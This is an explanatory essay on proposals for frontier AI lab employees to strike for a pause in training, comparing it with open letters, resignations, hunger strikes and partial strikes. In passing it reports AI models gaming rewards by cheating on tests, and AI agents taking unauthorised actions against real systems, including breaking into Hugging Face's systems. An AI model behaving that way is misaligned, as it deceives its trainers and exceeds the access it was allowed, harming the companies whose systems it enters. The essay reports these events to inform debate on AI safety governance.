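# Striking for a pause in frontier AI training: feasibility, precedents and effects

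## What is proposed, and how it differs from other protests

Some people propose that researchers and engineers at the companies building the most capable AI models jointly refuse to work until a named practice, such as large training runs, stops. They hope the threat of losing a few thousand hard-to-replace specialists could bring about a slowdown that executives and governments have not delivered.

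The main frontier labs are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Longer lists add Meta, xAI and the Chinese firms Alibaba and DeepSeek. People who favour a strike generally fear that AI is becoming more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control it. So far the idea exists only in a few forum posts and a draft pledge. No lab's staff had gone on strike for a pause by early December 2026.

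### What a training run is, and what halting one could mean

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them over weeks or months, and a frontier run is one intended to produce a model at least as capable as the current best. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of words, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, explains the best-known weakness of this stage, which is that a model can learn to collect the reward in a way its trainers never intended, for instance by cheating on the test.

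A training run needs several kinds of staff. Pretraining researchers choose the model's design and data mix, usually after many small experiments, while reinforcement-learning researchers build the tasks and the graders. Infrastructure engineers keep many thousands of chips working in sync and restart the run when some fail, which always happens at that scale. Data staff gather and clean the text. Evaluation staff measure what the partly trained model can do. Most of these people count as capability staff, whose work makes models more powerful. Safety staff work on making models controllable, honest and secure. The line between the two is blurry, since someone who builds a grader that is harder to cheat has probably also helped to build a more useful model. Many people would therefore be unsure whether a strike call addressed to "capability researchers" included them.

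A pause is a halt to a named kind of AI development, for a set time or until a stated condition holds. Applied to training, it could mean that a lab starts no new frontier run, that it stops the run now under way, or that it keeps every run below some ceiling on computation. These options would affect an employer quite differently. A lab that starts nothing new loses time and either leaves expensive chips idle or uses them to serve customers. A lab that stops a current run loses only the progress since it last saved the model's parameters, which labs do at regular intervals, and can resume from that copy. Under a ceiling, work continues, and models would keep improving because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. If strikers demanded an end to "large training runs" without saying whether that included reinforcement learning on a model that has already finished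 pretraining, nobody could tell whether a lab that continued such training had met the demand.

Labs can halt training temporarily, and some have already done so on their own initiative. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after their models took unauthorised actions against real systems during tests. Management chose when to stop and when to resume in those cases, whereas a strike would try to take part of that choice away from management.

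Pacing is the looser term, and means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, popularized the term. In it, lab employees sought the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, contrasted pacing with the summer's pauses, telling Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

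### Strikes, letters, resignations and fasts

In a conditional strike, workers jointly refuse to work until a named demand is met, and they intend to keep their jobs. Here the demand is a pause in frontier AI training. The strikers' leverage is the harm they can do to their employer by withholding their work. Most other protests against AI development lack at least one of these features.

Unlike a strike, an open letter does not withhold labor. When Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but so had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who would be very unlikely to join a strike against his own company.

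A resignation withholds labour permanently, and usually one person at a time. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that, unlike in earlier departures, key colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Coxon's post drew more than 170 million views in about ten days, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). The resignation attracted a great deal of publicity, but it gave Anthropic nothing to agree to, because Coxon had not offered to come back on any terms. He said that part of resigning was "a feeling of hopelessness about the future", whereas a striker has to believe that the employer might still give way.

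Mass resignation comes much closer to the proposed strike. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees circulated a letter saying they would quit over the board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. They acted jointly and attached a condition, and Wolfe's (2023) headline, *OpenAI Basically Unionizes*, likened the episode to forming a union. However, they were threatening to leave for good, whereas strikers stop work and wait, and they wanted Altman reinstated rather than a pause in training.

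Other protests come from people who do not work at the labs. In a consumer boycott, such as the QuitGPT campaign against using ChatGPT, customers withhold money. According to Futurism, QuitGPT members were among nearly 200 people who demonstrated outside Anthropic to demand that Amodei publicly commit to a pause. A boycott can reduce a lab's revenue while its researchers keep working.

Unlike a labour strike, a hunger strike puts only moral pressure on a company, because the person fasting bears all the harm and the company can train models exactly as before. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reported that Elliot Callender began one outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 23 November 2026. Callender's first demand is that the company stop pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of designing and training their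 successors. The others are that Anthropic stop training and developing AI altogether, put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, and print a warning on its products under the title "AI might kill everyone". Callender also named two conditions for stopping before the demands are met: a decline in health past limits fixed beforehand, or finding a better use of the time. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a fast outside the same offices that lasted 30 days, while others fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. The demands of hunger strikers resemble those of a labour strike, and Callender's go well beyond what most strike proposals ask.

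A partial strike is the hardest case to classify. Staff keep working and being paid but refuse some of their assigned tasks. People seeking a union at Google DeepMind have considered a version they call a research strike, according to *DeepMind London Unionizes, Cracks Google's Pentagon Pitch*, published by autokaam, a minor outlet whose details deserve some caution. Participants would hold back work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, but keep shipping small updates so that managers couldn't tell who was taking part. This would protect individuals but make the protest less clear, since managers might attribute slow progress to a hard problem. An open partial strike, in which named people announce that they will do only safety work, would avoid that drawback but expose them to much more risk.

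### Four versions of the idea

The earliest proposal considered here is *Stop pushing the bus*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about the dangers of AI. It was online by 31 March 2023, days after a widely publicised open letter called for a six-month moratorium on training the most powerful systems. The post compares AI developers to people paid by the step to push a bus full of children towards a precipice, and argues that fear that others will collect the money is no reason to keep pushing. It proposes that researchers and developers strike without their leaders, and imagines each of them displaying a desk plaque that refuses capability work while safety lags behind. They would resume work when safety caught up with current capability, and stop again if it fell behind.

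The first reply objected that an employer can end a strike over pay by raising pay, but would have no way to bring these strikers back. Their job is capability work, and safety research would need years to catch up even if all capability work stopped tomorrow. On this view, the post was really telling capability workers to demand a transfer or quit. A further reply granted that this was not the kind of strike that seeks concessions from employers. I think most readers would agree that the objection succeeds against the plaque. It also provides a useful test for the later versions, which is whether the employer could do something that would end the strike by the next day.

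A second LessWrong post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, urged individual employees to resign. It mentions Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in May 2023 and warned of the technology's dangers, so that passage dates from then or later. The call for a strike came in the comments, where one person objected that whoever replaced a worried researcher would probably care less about the danger, and that it might be better to stay until many lab workers could press for a pause together. The reply was that workers should strike now and demand that labs drop capability research in favour of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Someone else recommended a union. The first commenter thought a strike at that point would just get people fired, but might accomplish something in a year or two.

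Three years later, in May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge. Signatories would agree to stop advancing AI models for at least K months once at least N employees at each frontier lab had signed. The draft leaves both numbers open. It names seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and raises the question of whether the plan would still be worthwhile without the Chinese ones. Signatories could take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or hold a partial strike by turning up but refusing everything except safety projects. The plan was to survey lab employees first, to learn whether any wording would attract them, and only then to build a website for collecting pledges. The writer could not lead the project at the time, so invited others to take it up.

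The word "conditional" has two meanings here. The pledge is conditional because nobody stops work until enough people have signed, whereas a conditional strike continues until the demand is met or the strikers give up. A campaign could have both features, but the May 2026 draft has only the first, since its signatories would go back after K months whatever their employers had done.

Mo Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, put forward the most recent version on LessWrong in November. It calls for a strike of two weeks to a month at all the major labs in the United States and China, joined by technical AI researchers who work in government, in non-profit organisations or independently. Safety staff would strike too, whereas the earlier versions would have exempted safety work or moved more people into it. Abu Baker argues that a strike by safety staff alone would have considerable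 effect, because unsolved safety problems already hold up capabilities. The strikers would spend the time on policy, lobbying and advocacy to make progress towards an international framework for a pause, and governments and chief executives who made no progress would risk further strikes. Abu Baker called the plan "an idea rather than a confident proposal" and asked readers where it would fail.

| Version | Who stops | What they demand | For how long | What ends it |
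|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop pushing the bus* (March 2023) | Researchers and developers doing capability work | No concession from the employer | Open-ended | Safety catches up with current capability |
| Comments on *Do you work at an AI lab?* (2023 or later) | Worried lab employees | Labs drop capability research for alignment research | Open-ended | Labs agree to the switch |
| *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) | Signatories at each frontier lab, once enough have signed | No concession; the aim is to slow the race and alert governments | At least K months | The time runs out |
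| Mo Abu Baker (November 2026) | Technical AI researchers inside and outside the labs, safety staff included | Progress towards an international framework for a pause | Two weeks to a month | The time runs out, with more strikes possible |

The rough demand in the comment thread does best on the Monday-to-Tuesday test because a lab's management could in principle grant it, though doing so would be ruinous. Abu Baker's more moderate demand is for an international framework, which no single employer can deliver. None of the four demands is the narrow kind that a lab could most easily concede, such as a promise not to start its next frontier run before a certain date.

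### Where things stood in December 2026

The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) concerns guards at the California offices of several technology companies. The guards work for staffing agencies and voted to authorize a strike over unfair labour practices. Headlines like this one from the autumn could suggest that the labs' own staff were close to striking.

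The union drive at Google DeepMind is more relevant, though it too began with a different grievance. Nolan (2026) reported in May, in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that UK staff launched it after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 staff are eligible, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED; Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives 1,200. The organisers want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially work that would help armies to automate killing. That would write a limited form of partial refusal into the employment agreement but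 would not by itself stop a training run. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who took part in the drive before resigning, told Steinhorn that the labs "cannot afford strikes", but added: "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

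## The case for a conditional strike

The four proposals ask for different things, but their supporters share most of one argument. In their own terms, it runs like this:

1. Many people at the labs think their work could end in catastrophe, and they carry on because stopping alone would change nothing.
2. Chief executives say that no company can stop alone, and governments have not made the companies stop together.
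3. A few thousand technical staff at a handful of companies could stop the work together, which neither executives nor governments have done.
4. Giving up pay would tell the public more about how worried these people are than another signature would.
5. Staff can do this only while the labs still need them, so waiting has a price.

Supporters also take for granted that a pause would make a catastrophe less likely.

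### From private worry to joint refusal

Some senior staff have stated their fears openly. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, while others thought the problem of control could be fixed.

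A strike would depend on capability staff, and it is less clear how far they share these fears. Hubinger and Marks both run safety teams. Coxon worked on training methods, but said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". It is also not known whether worried people stay at work because they feel powerless. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* offers this only as a hypothesis, and acknowledges that some researchers may think their own work is harmless or the benefits are worth the risk. A way of acting together would not persuade those researchers to strike.

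The executives' position is easier to document. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called for development to slow down (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). The July letter on pacing, which both companies endorsed, attributes labs' unwillingness to slow down alone to "intense competitive pressure." Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, because all the labs might be safer if they all slowed down, but each expects to lose by slowing while the others continue. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

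Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. So a lab can evidently stop alone for some weeks, but nobody has shown that one could do so for long.

President Trump called the proposals for a slowdown a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). State lawmakers in Illinois and California have taken up bills on transparency and independent audits, but such rules alone would not slow a training run.

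A strike appeals to people who accept all this because it could begin at every lab in the same week, so that no lab gained on the others. Mo Abu Baker writes that if chief executives and countries cannot coordinate a pause, a few thousand researchers could "mandate it". The researchers also face a dilemma, because a walkout at only one lab would help its rivals. The May 2026 pledge therefore takes effect only when enough people at every lab have signed.

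The number of labs that must take part depends on how long the strike lasts. Abu Baker argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be enough for a month-long strike, because Chinese developers are too far behind to catch up in that time. A reply to Abu Baker's post noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and that an OpenAI model had first beaten that score six months earlier. One commenter on the May pledge concluded that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff too, because they expected labs such as xAI to be two to five months behind the leaders.

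Researchers have influence over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI staff say they helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. It is doubtful that the July letter directly caused the summer's training pauses, although Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought it did. Altman said that a security breach forced OpenAI's pause, after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

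All of these are brief delays or concessions on politics. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, a sympathetic article from May 2026, Lovely argues that AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but doubts that the workers can steer the companies away from "what they're trying to do most". Lovely takes that to be building AI that can replace human workers, which the labs pursue through frontier training.

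### What giving up pay tells other people

In economics, a costly signal is an act that reveals something about a person because it would not be worth doing if that thing were false. Suppose one researcher fears a catastrophe and another does not but wants to look responsible. The first gains more from being believed. If an act requires giving up more than the second researcher would gain but less than the first would, only the first will do it, and outsiders can tell the two apart. Both may sign a statement, because signing requires giving up so little.

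A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose outsiders think half of a lab's researchers are seriously worried. If 90% of the worried researchers and 60% of the others would sign a letter, a signature raises the chance that the signer is worried from 50% to 60%. If 20% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others would give up a month's pay, someone who does so is about 95% likely to be worried.

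Signing the July letter carried little risk, because Amodei signed it and the employers endorsed it within hours. It may still have been risky for some people, since 267 of the 1,134 who had signed by 28 July did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*.

The May 2026 draft adds that continuing to work also sends a signal, because the public may conclude that the technology cannot be very dangerous if the people who know it best work on it every day. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to a whole company. It questions whether others would keep building the technology after a firm worth hundreds of billions had closed because it thought its own product too dangerous.

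It is uncertain how much a striker would give up. Two weeks without pay means little to someone with a nine-figure package, so the best-paid researchers would make a serious sacrifice only if they lost their jobs or unvested shares. Abu Baker expects that risk to be much lower if people act together and in good faith, at companies whose chief executives already accept the need to slow down. A lower risk would help organisers recruit strikers, but it would also make the strike less impressive to outsiders.

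Coxon's resignation looks like good evidence that sacrifice gets attention. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon left after four months, two months before any shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, a previous employer. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) compares the reach of Coxon's post with that of two similar posts: Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which got roughly 1 million in two days.

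However, Coxon's post already had more than 115 million views when Axios revealed the lost shares, so the sacrifice that set this resignation apart probably explains little of the post's reach. Lichtenberg suggests that it spread because colleagues backed Coxon's account, the public had turned against data centres during 2026, and people often repeat a claim when they see others repeating it. Lichtenberg also points out that the size of the audience does not make the claim any more credible than Sharma's was.

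A walkout that halts product development would be hard to dismiss as a marketing stunt. It would do less to answer another suspicion held by critics of the labs' safety letters, that the leading companies want to keep newcomers out. A striker who owns shares in a leading lab might still gain from a pause that preserved the companies' current ranking.

### Why supporters want to act soon

Lovely observes that AI researchers are working to make themselves obsolete. Once AI systems can do AI research, a company can replace its most expensive staff with chips, and a threat to stop work loses its force. Supporters disagree about when that will happen. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a LessWrong post written soon after Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon early in 2026, suggests that safety researchers may be scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. It also predicts that the labs will be less responsive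 to their researchers once they answer to public shareholders. In November Abu Baker wrote that the next 6 to 12 months might be the last chance, and linked to OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 16 months after the post.

Commenters on *AI safety has 12 months left* disagreed about whether safety staff had any leverage to lose. One said the staff already had none, and another called that "really, really false". A third suggested that labs might pay for safety research only to keep their star capability researchers happy, in which case those researchers hold the leverage.

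Striking too early is also risky. In the comments on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one person warned that an early strike would just get people fired. Another replied that firing well-known researchers would look terrible, and that waiting a year or two might be too late. An organiser has to find a time when enough staff are alarmed and the lab still cannot manage without them. As AI advances, growing evidence of danger alarms more staff, but the lab also becomes less dependent on them.

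### If too few people sign

According to the May 2026 draft, a pledge would help even if it never took effect. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. A website would show how many people had signed at each lab, with the labs' names disguised (for example, 27 at one and 98 at another). A high count would show government that many insiders were ready to make a sacrifice. A small number of signatures would supposedly also strengthen the case for regulation, by showing that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry cannot be left to regulate itself.

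A low count would be weak evidence that insiders are not worried, though an opponent of regulation would read it as proof. If the invented numbers for giving up a month's pay are applied to the pledge, a researcher who declines to sign is still about 45% likely to be seriously worried, compared with 50% beforehand, because most of the worried researchers would not have signed either.

Still, the draft cannot treat both a high and a low number of pledges as evidence that insiders see a grave danger. If many pledges are evidence that they do, few pledges must be evidence, however slight, that they don't. A failed pledge could nevertheless help the case for regulation, which depends on the claims that the danger is grave and that the industry will not restrain itself. A low count would weaken the first claim but strengthen the second. It would therefore be useful mainly with officials who already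 believe in the danger, and would give the rest an excuse not to regulate.

The July letter shows that the way support is reported affects how large it seems. Headlines gave the number of signers, which sounded large. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the share of staff who signed at about 4%, though much higher among the best-known names. A pledge site could publish the share of pretraining researchers, for example, who had signed. That would be more informative than a raw count, but it would make it easier for an employer to guess who had signed.

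A high count would need some discounting too, because people risk little by pledging while names are secret and the trigger is far off. Some might well withdraw as the count approaches the trigger and the risk becomes real.

The draft's best protection against a misleading count is its plan to survey staff first. If most respondents said they thought the work was dangerous but feared for their jobs or visas, the organisers could use the survey as evidence to explain a low count, rather than relying on their word alone.

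### Whether a lab could say yes

The first critic of the 2023 post about the bus objected that people who refuse all the work they were hired for are resigning or asking for a transfer, not striking. The distinction matters because a company has a reason to negotiate with people who will come back on stated terms, but can only replace people who will never do the job again.

One answer is that strikers need not be bargaining. A commenter in the same thread thought a walkout would help shift policy simply because people could point to it in political debates. Abu Baker's strike would end after two to four weeks whatever the employers did, so everyone would have a way back to work. But a company that knew the end date could wait, leaving the strikers to rely almost entirely on publicity.

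The other answer is to demand something the company can grant and survive. A lab could promise that for six months it will not start a training run larger than its largest so far. The halts in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic's delay to January suggest that labs can survive a stop of several weeks. Six months would be much harder, especially if rivals carried on.

Staff could instead demand reassignment to safety work. Management could agree to that in a day, but for any one person it is the same as the transfer request that the objector described. The lab could move its 50 most worried researchers and continue training with everyone else. Reassignment would seriously constrain training only if the strikers demanded it for a large fixed share of capability staff, along with the chips they use.

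Public support for a treaty would be the easiest demand for a lab to meet, but it would also change the least. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, and both it and OpenAI endorsed the July letter, so strikers who won another such statement would have gained almost nothing. They might do better to make demands about the company's political spending, which is easier to check.

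Companies also let promises lapse. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an independent ethics board, which Lovely says met in 2015 and never again. DeepMind staff who are now seeking a union are demanding another ethics body, but Google could agree to that without changing anything else it does.

A demand can also be easy to grant because it covers releasing models but not training them. During a hunger strike outside DeepMind in September 2025, Michael Trazzi asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit to releasing no new frontier models if rival labs did the same, according to Particle News' *Hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind push for coordinated pause*. The condition about rivals addresses the fear of stopping alone. But a lab could keep that promise while training ever stronger models for its own use, and Mills reports that unreleased models caused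 some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents.

### Rewriting a vague demand

In the comments on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one person told staff to demand an immediate, indefinite pause, with everyone working only on alignment until someone solves it. No lab could tell whether it had complied. The demand doesn't say which activities must stop or who decides that alignment is solved, and it gives no date on which anyone may go back to ordinary work. A version that a lab could answer might read:

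> From 1 February to 31 July 2027 the company will not train any model with more computation than it used for the largest model it had finished by 31 January. Pretraining and reinforcement learning on the same model count together, and the limit covers runs already under way. An auditor acceptable to both the company and the strikers will inspect the computing logs and report each month whether the company has kept to the limit. Staff will return to work on the day the company signs, and will stop again if the auditor reports a breach or loses access to the logs. Larger runs may restart on 1 August 2027.

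Counting all the computation spent on one model prevents the lab from evading the limit by splitting a large run into two smaller ones. The end date lets managers estimate what they would lose by agreeing, which they cannot do for an indefinite pause. The auditor can check compliance by reading logs, without having to judge whether alignment is solved. Like any ceiling on computation, the limit would slow progress without stopping it.

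A lab could still refuse by arguing that its competitors had promised nothing. Organisers could respond by borrowing Trazzi's condition, so that the limit takes effect once two named rivals have signed the same text. An executive who has said that no lab can stop alone would then need a different reason to refuse. But the most reluctant of the three labs would decide whether and when the pause began.

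## The case for persuasion, resignation or carrying on

An employee could share the fears behind the strike proposals and still refuse to join. Some worried staff think they do more good by staying and arguing, and others by leaving and speaking out. Many of their colleagues see no reason to stop.

### Staying inside

The best argument for staying at a lab is that an employee who tests models can delay a release without persuading any executives, if the results trigger a safety rule. Employees draft a lab's written safety limits, build the tests, check models against the limits before release and interpret the results. OpenAI sets out its limits in its preparedness framework, whose highest level of risk is "critical". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the company has pledged to pause development at that level until it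 has better controls. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its model GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical".

Staff who stay would also be there to help carry out a pause if one became possible. If governments agreed to limit training runs, someone would have to decide which runs the limit covered, show inspectors the right logs, and notice if a manager found a way round it. Outsiders could do some of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access much like an employee's. But outsiders would probably depend on staff to tell them where to look.

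Researchers can influence companies they never join. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates name the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about. Amodei also has an interest in making the claim about rivals' responses, because he is a chief executive who needs to attract staff. If he is broadly right, though, labs already respond to what scarce researchers want, without a strike.

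### What the July letter asked for

The largest attempt at persuasion so far is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of a few sentences that lab employees published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers write that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. They say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warn of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. The signers argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical tools and institutions to slow everyone together. Their one request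 is that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools and institutions.

The staff who signed the letter asked nothing of their employers. According to Nolan, the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter therefore looks more like staff and management lobbying Washington together than like staff putting pressure on management.

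Many senior managers signed the letter. Besides Dario Amodei, the signers included the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed too, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic endorsed the letter and said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need. OpenAI said AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

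SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signers on its first day. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, reported 1,224 a day later. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* gave a count of more than 1,290 by 30 July, and the programmer Simon Willison gave 1,324 in early August. In September Nolan still put the number at "more than 1,300". So the letter gained 90 names on its second day and had almost stopped growing within a week, at roughly 5% of the labs' staff, even though signing required so little of them.

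The share of employees who signed varied between companies. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, divided the signatures on the first evening by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The signers' jobs varied too. akrolsmir's copy of the list includes OpenAI's pretraining systems lead and its technical lead for pretraining data, who might be hard to do without during a training run. It also includes an Anthropic recruiter and someone who sells to the public sector.

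The signers also disagreed about stopping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". One OpenAI signer, Vie McCoy, did not favour stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. A colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another, Geoff Penington, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find but now half wished they were harder. An organiser would be badly mistaken to treat all 1,324 signatures as potential strike pledges.

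The letter's vague wording helped it attract this range of people. Mowshowitz argues that because the letter asked only for preparations and avoided the word "pause", people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether to act yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligent AI, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately, and its engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

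### What followed, and who deserves the credit

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after news broke that it was slowing the release. Nolan reports that on 28 August, a month after the letter appeared, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model. The following week Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the letter's most senior signers, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

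At the end of September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, who had signed the July letter, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). This is probably the clearest public example of what a worried insider can do by staying, although OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

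Anthropic's delay went further because it affected training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the main reasons were to improve security for the model's parameters and to improve alignment, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough, and Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

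Some staff were not reassured. Mills reported on 24 November that researchers feared executives would choose profits over safety, and that employees at more than one company thought their executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned the pretraining delay. Anthropic had therefore decided on the delay before the article appeared, so the article cannot have caused it, but managers may have heard the same complaints earlier.

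A reasonable test of staff influence is whether staff asked for a specific thing and managers then did it, despite having resisted it. Greg Brockman's abandoned political donation comes close to passing. The decisions on GPT-6.1 and on Anthropic's pretraining do not, because there is no public record of staff asking for either one and both companies gave their own reasons. The companies also faced other pressures. Their models had broken into real companies' systems, and Anthropic was preparing to go public, which it did in November.

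Staff can fairly claim a smaller part. Employees presumably ran the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. Amodei used the letter's language of pacing in the titles of two essays. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Commenters on *Do you work at an AI lab?* had wanted lab staff to strike for roughly that. If the commenter on StanislavKrym's post has read the essay correctly, Anthropic's staff got part of it without striking, which is some evidence for persuasion even if nobody can say who persuaded the company.

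Supporters of a strike can answer that persuasion has so far won only what management was willing to give. Managers chose how long each delay would last, and a company can go on training while a failed safety test holds back a release. Managers can also amend the rules that give evaluators the power to stop a release, though there may be good reasons for doing so. In August OpenAI was rewriting its preparedness framework, on the grounds that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

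Strikers and persuaders agree that worried people should not quit, since only employees can strike. They disagree about when to use up the goodwill they have as trusted colleagues. Someone who joins a failed strike may lose their place in the meetings where safety decisions happen, which is a good reason to wait. But there will nearly always be a more important decision ahead, and a person who keeps saving their influence for it may never use it.

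### Leaving and speaking out

Part of the case for resigning doesn't depend on results. Someone who believes their employer is risking other people's lives may think it wrong to help, even if a replacement will do the same work next month. Resigning ends their own involvement, and they can do it without anyone else's agreement.

Resigning also makes it easier to speak publicly and to be believed. A company can decide which employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts, and employees who want to keep that permission learn to be careful. Listeners tend to discount what they hear from someone whose salary depends on the company.

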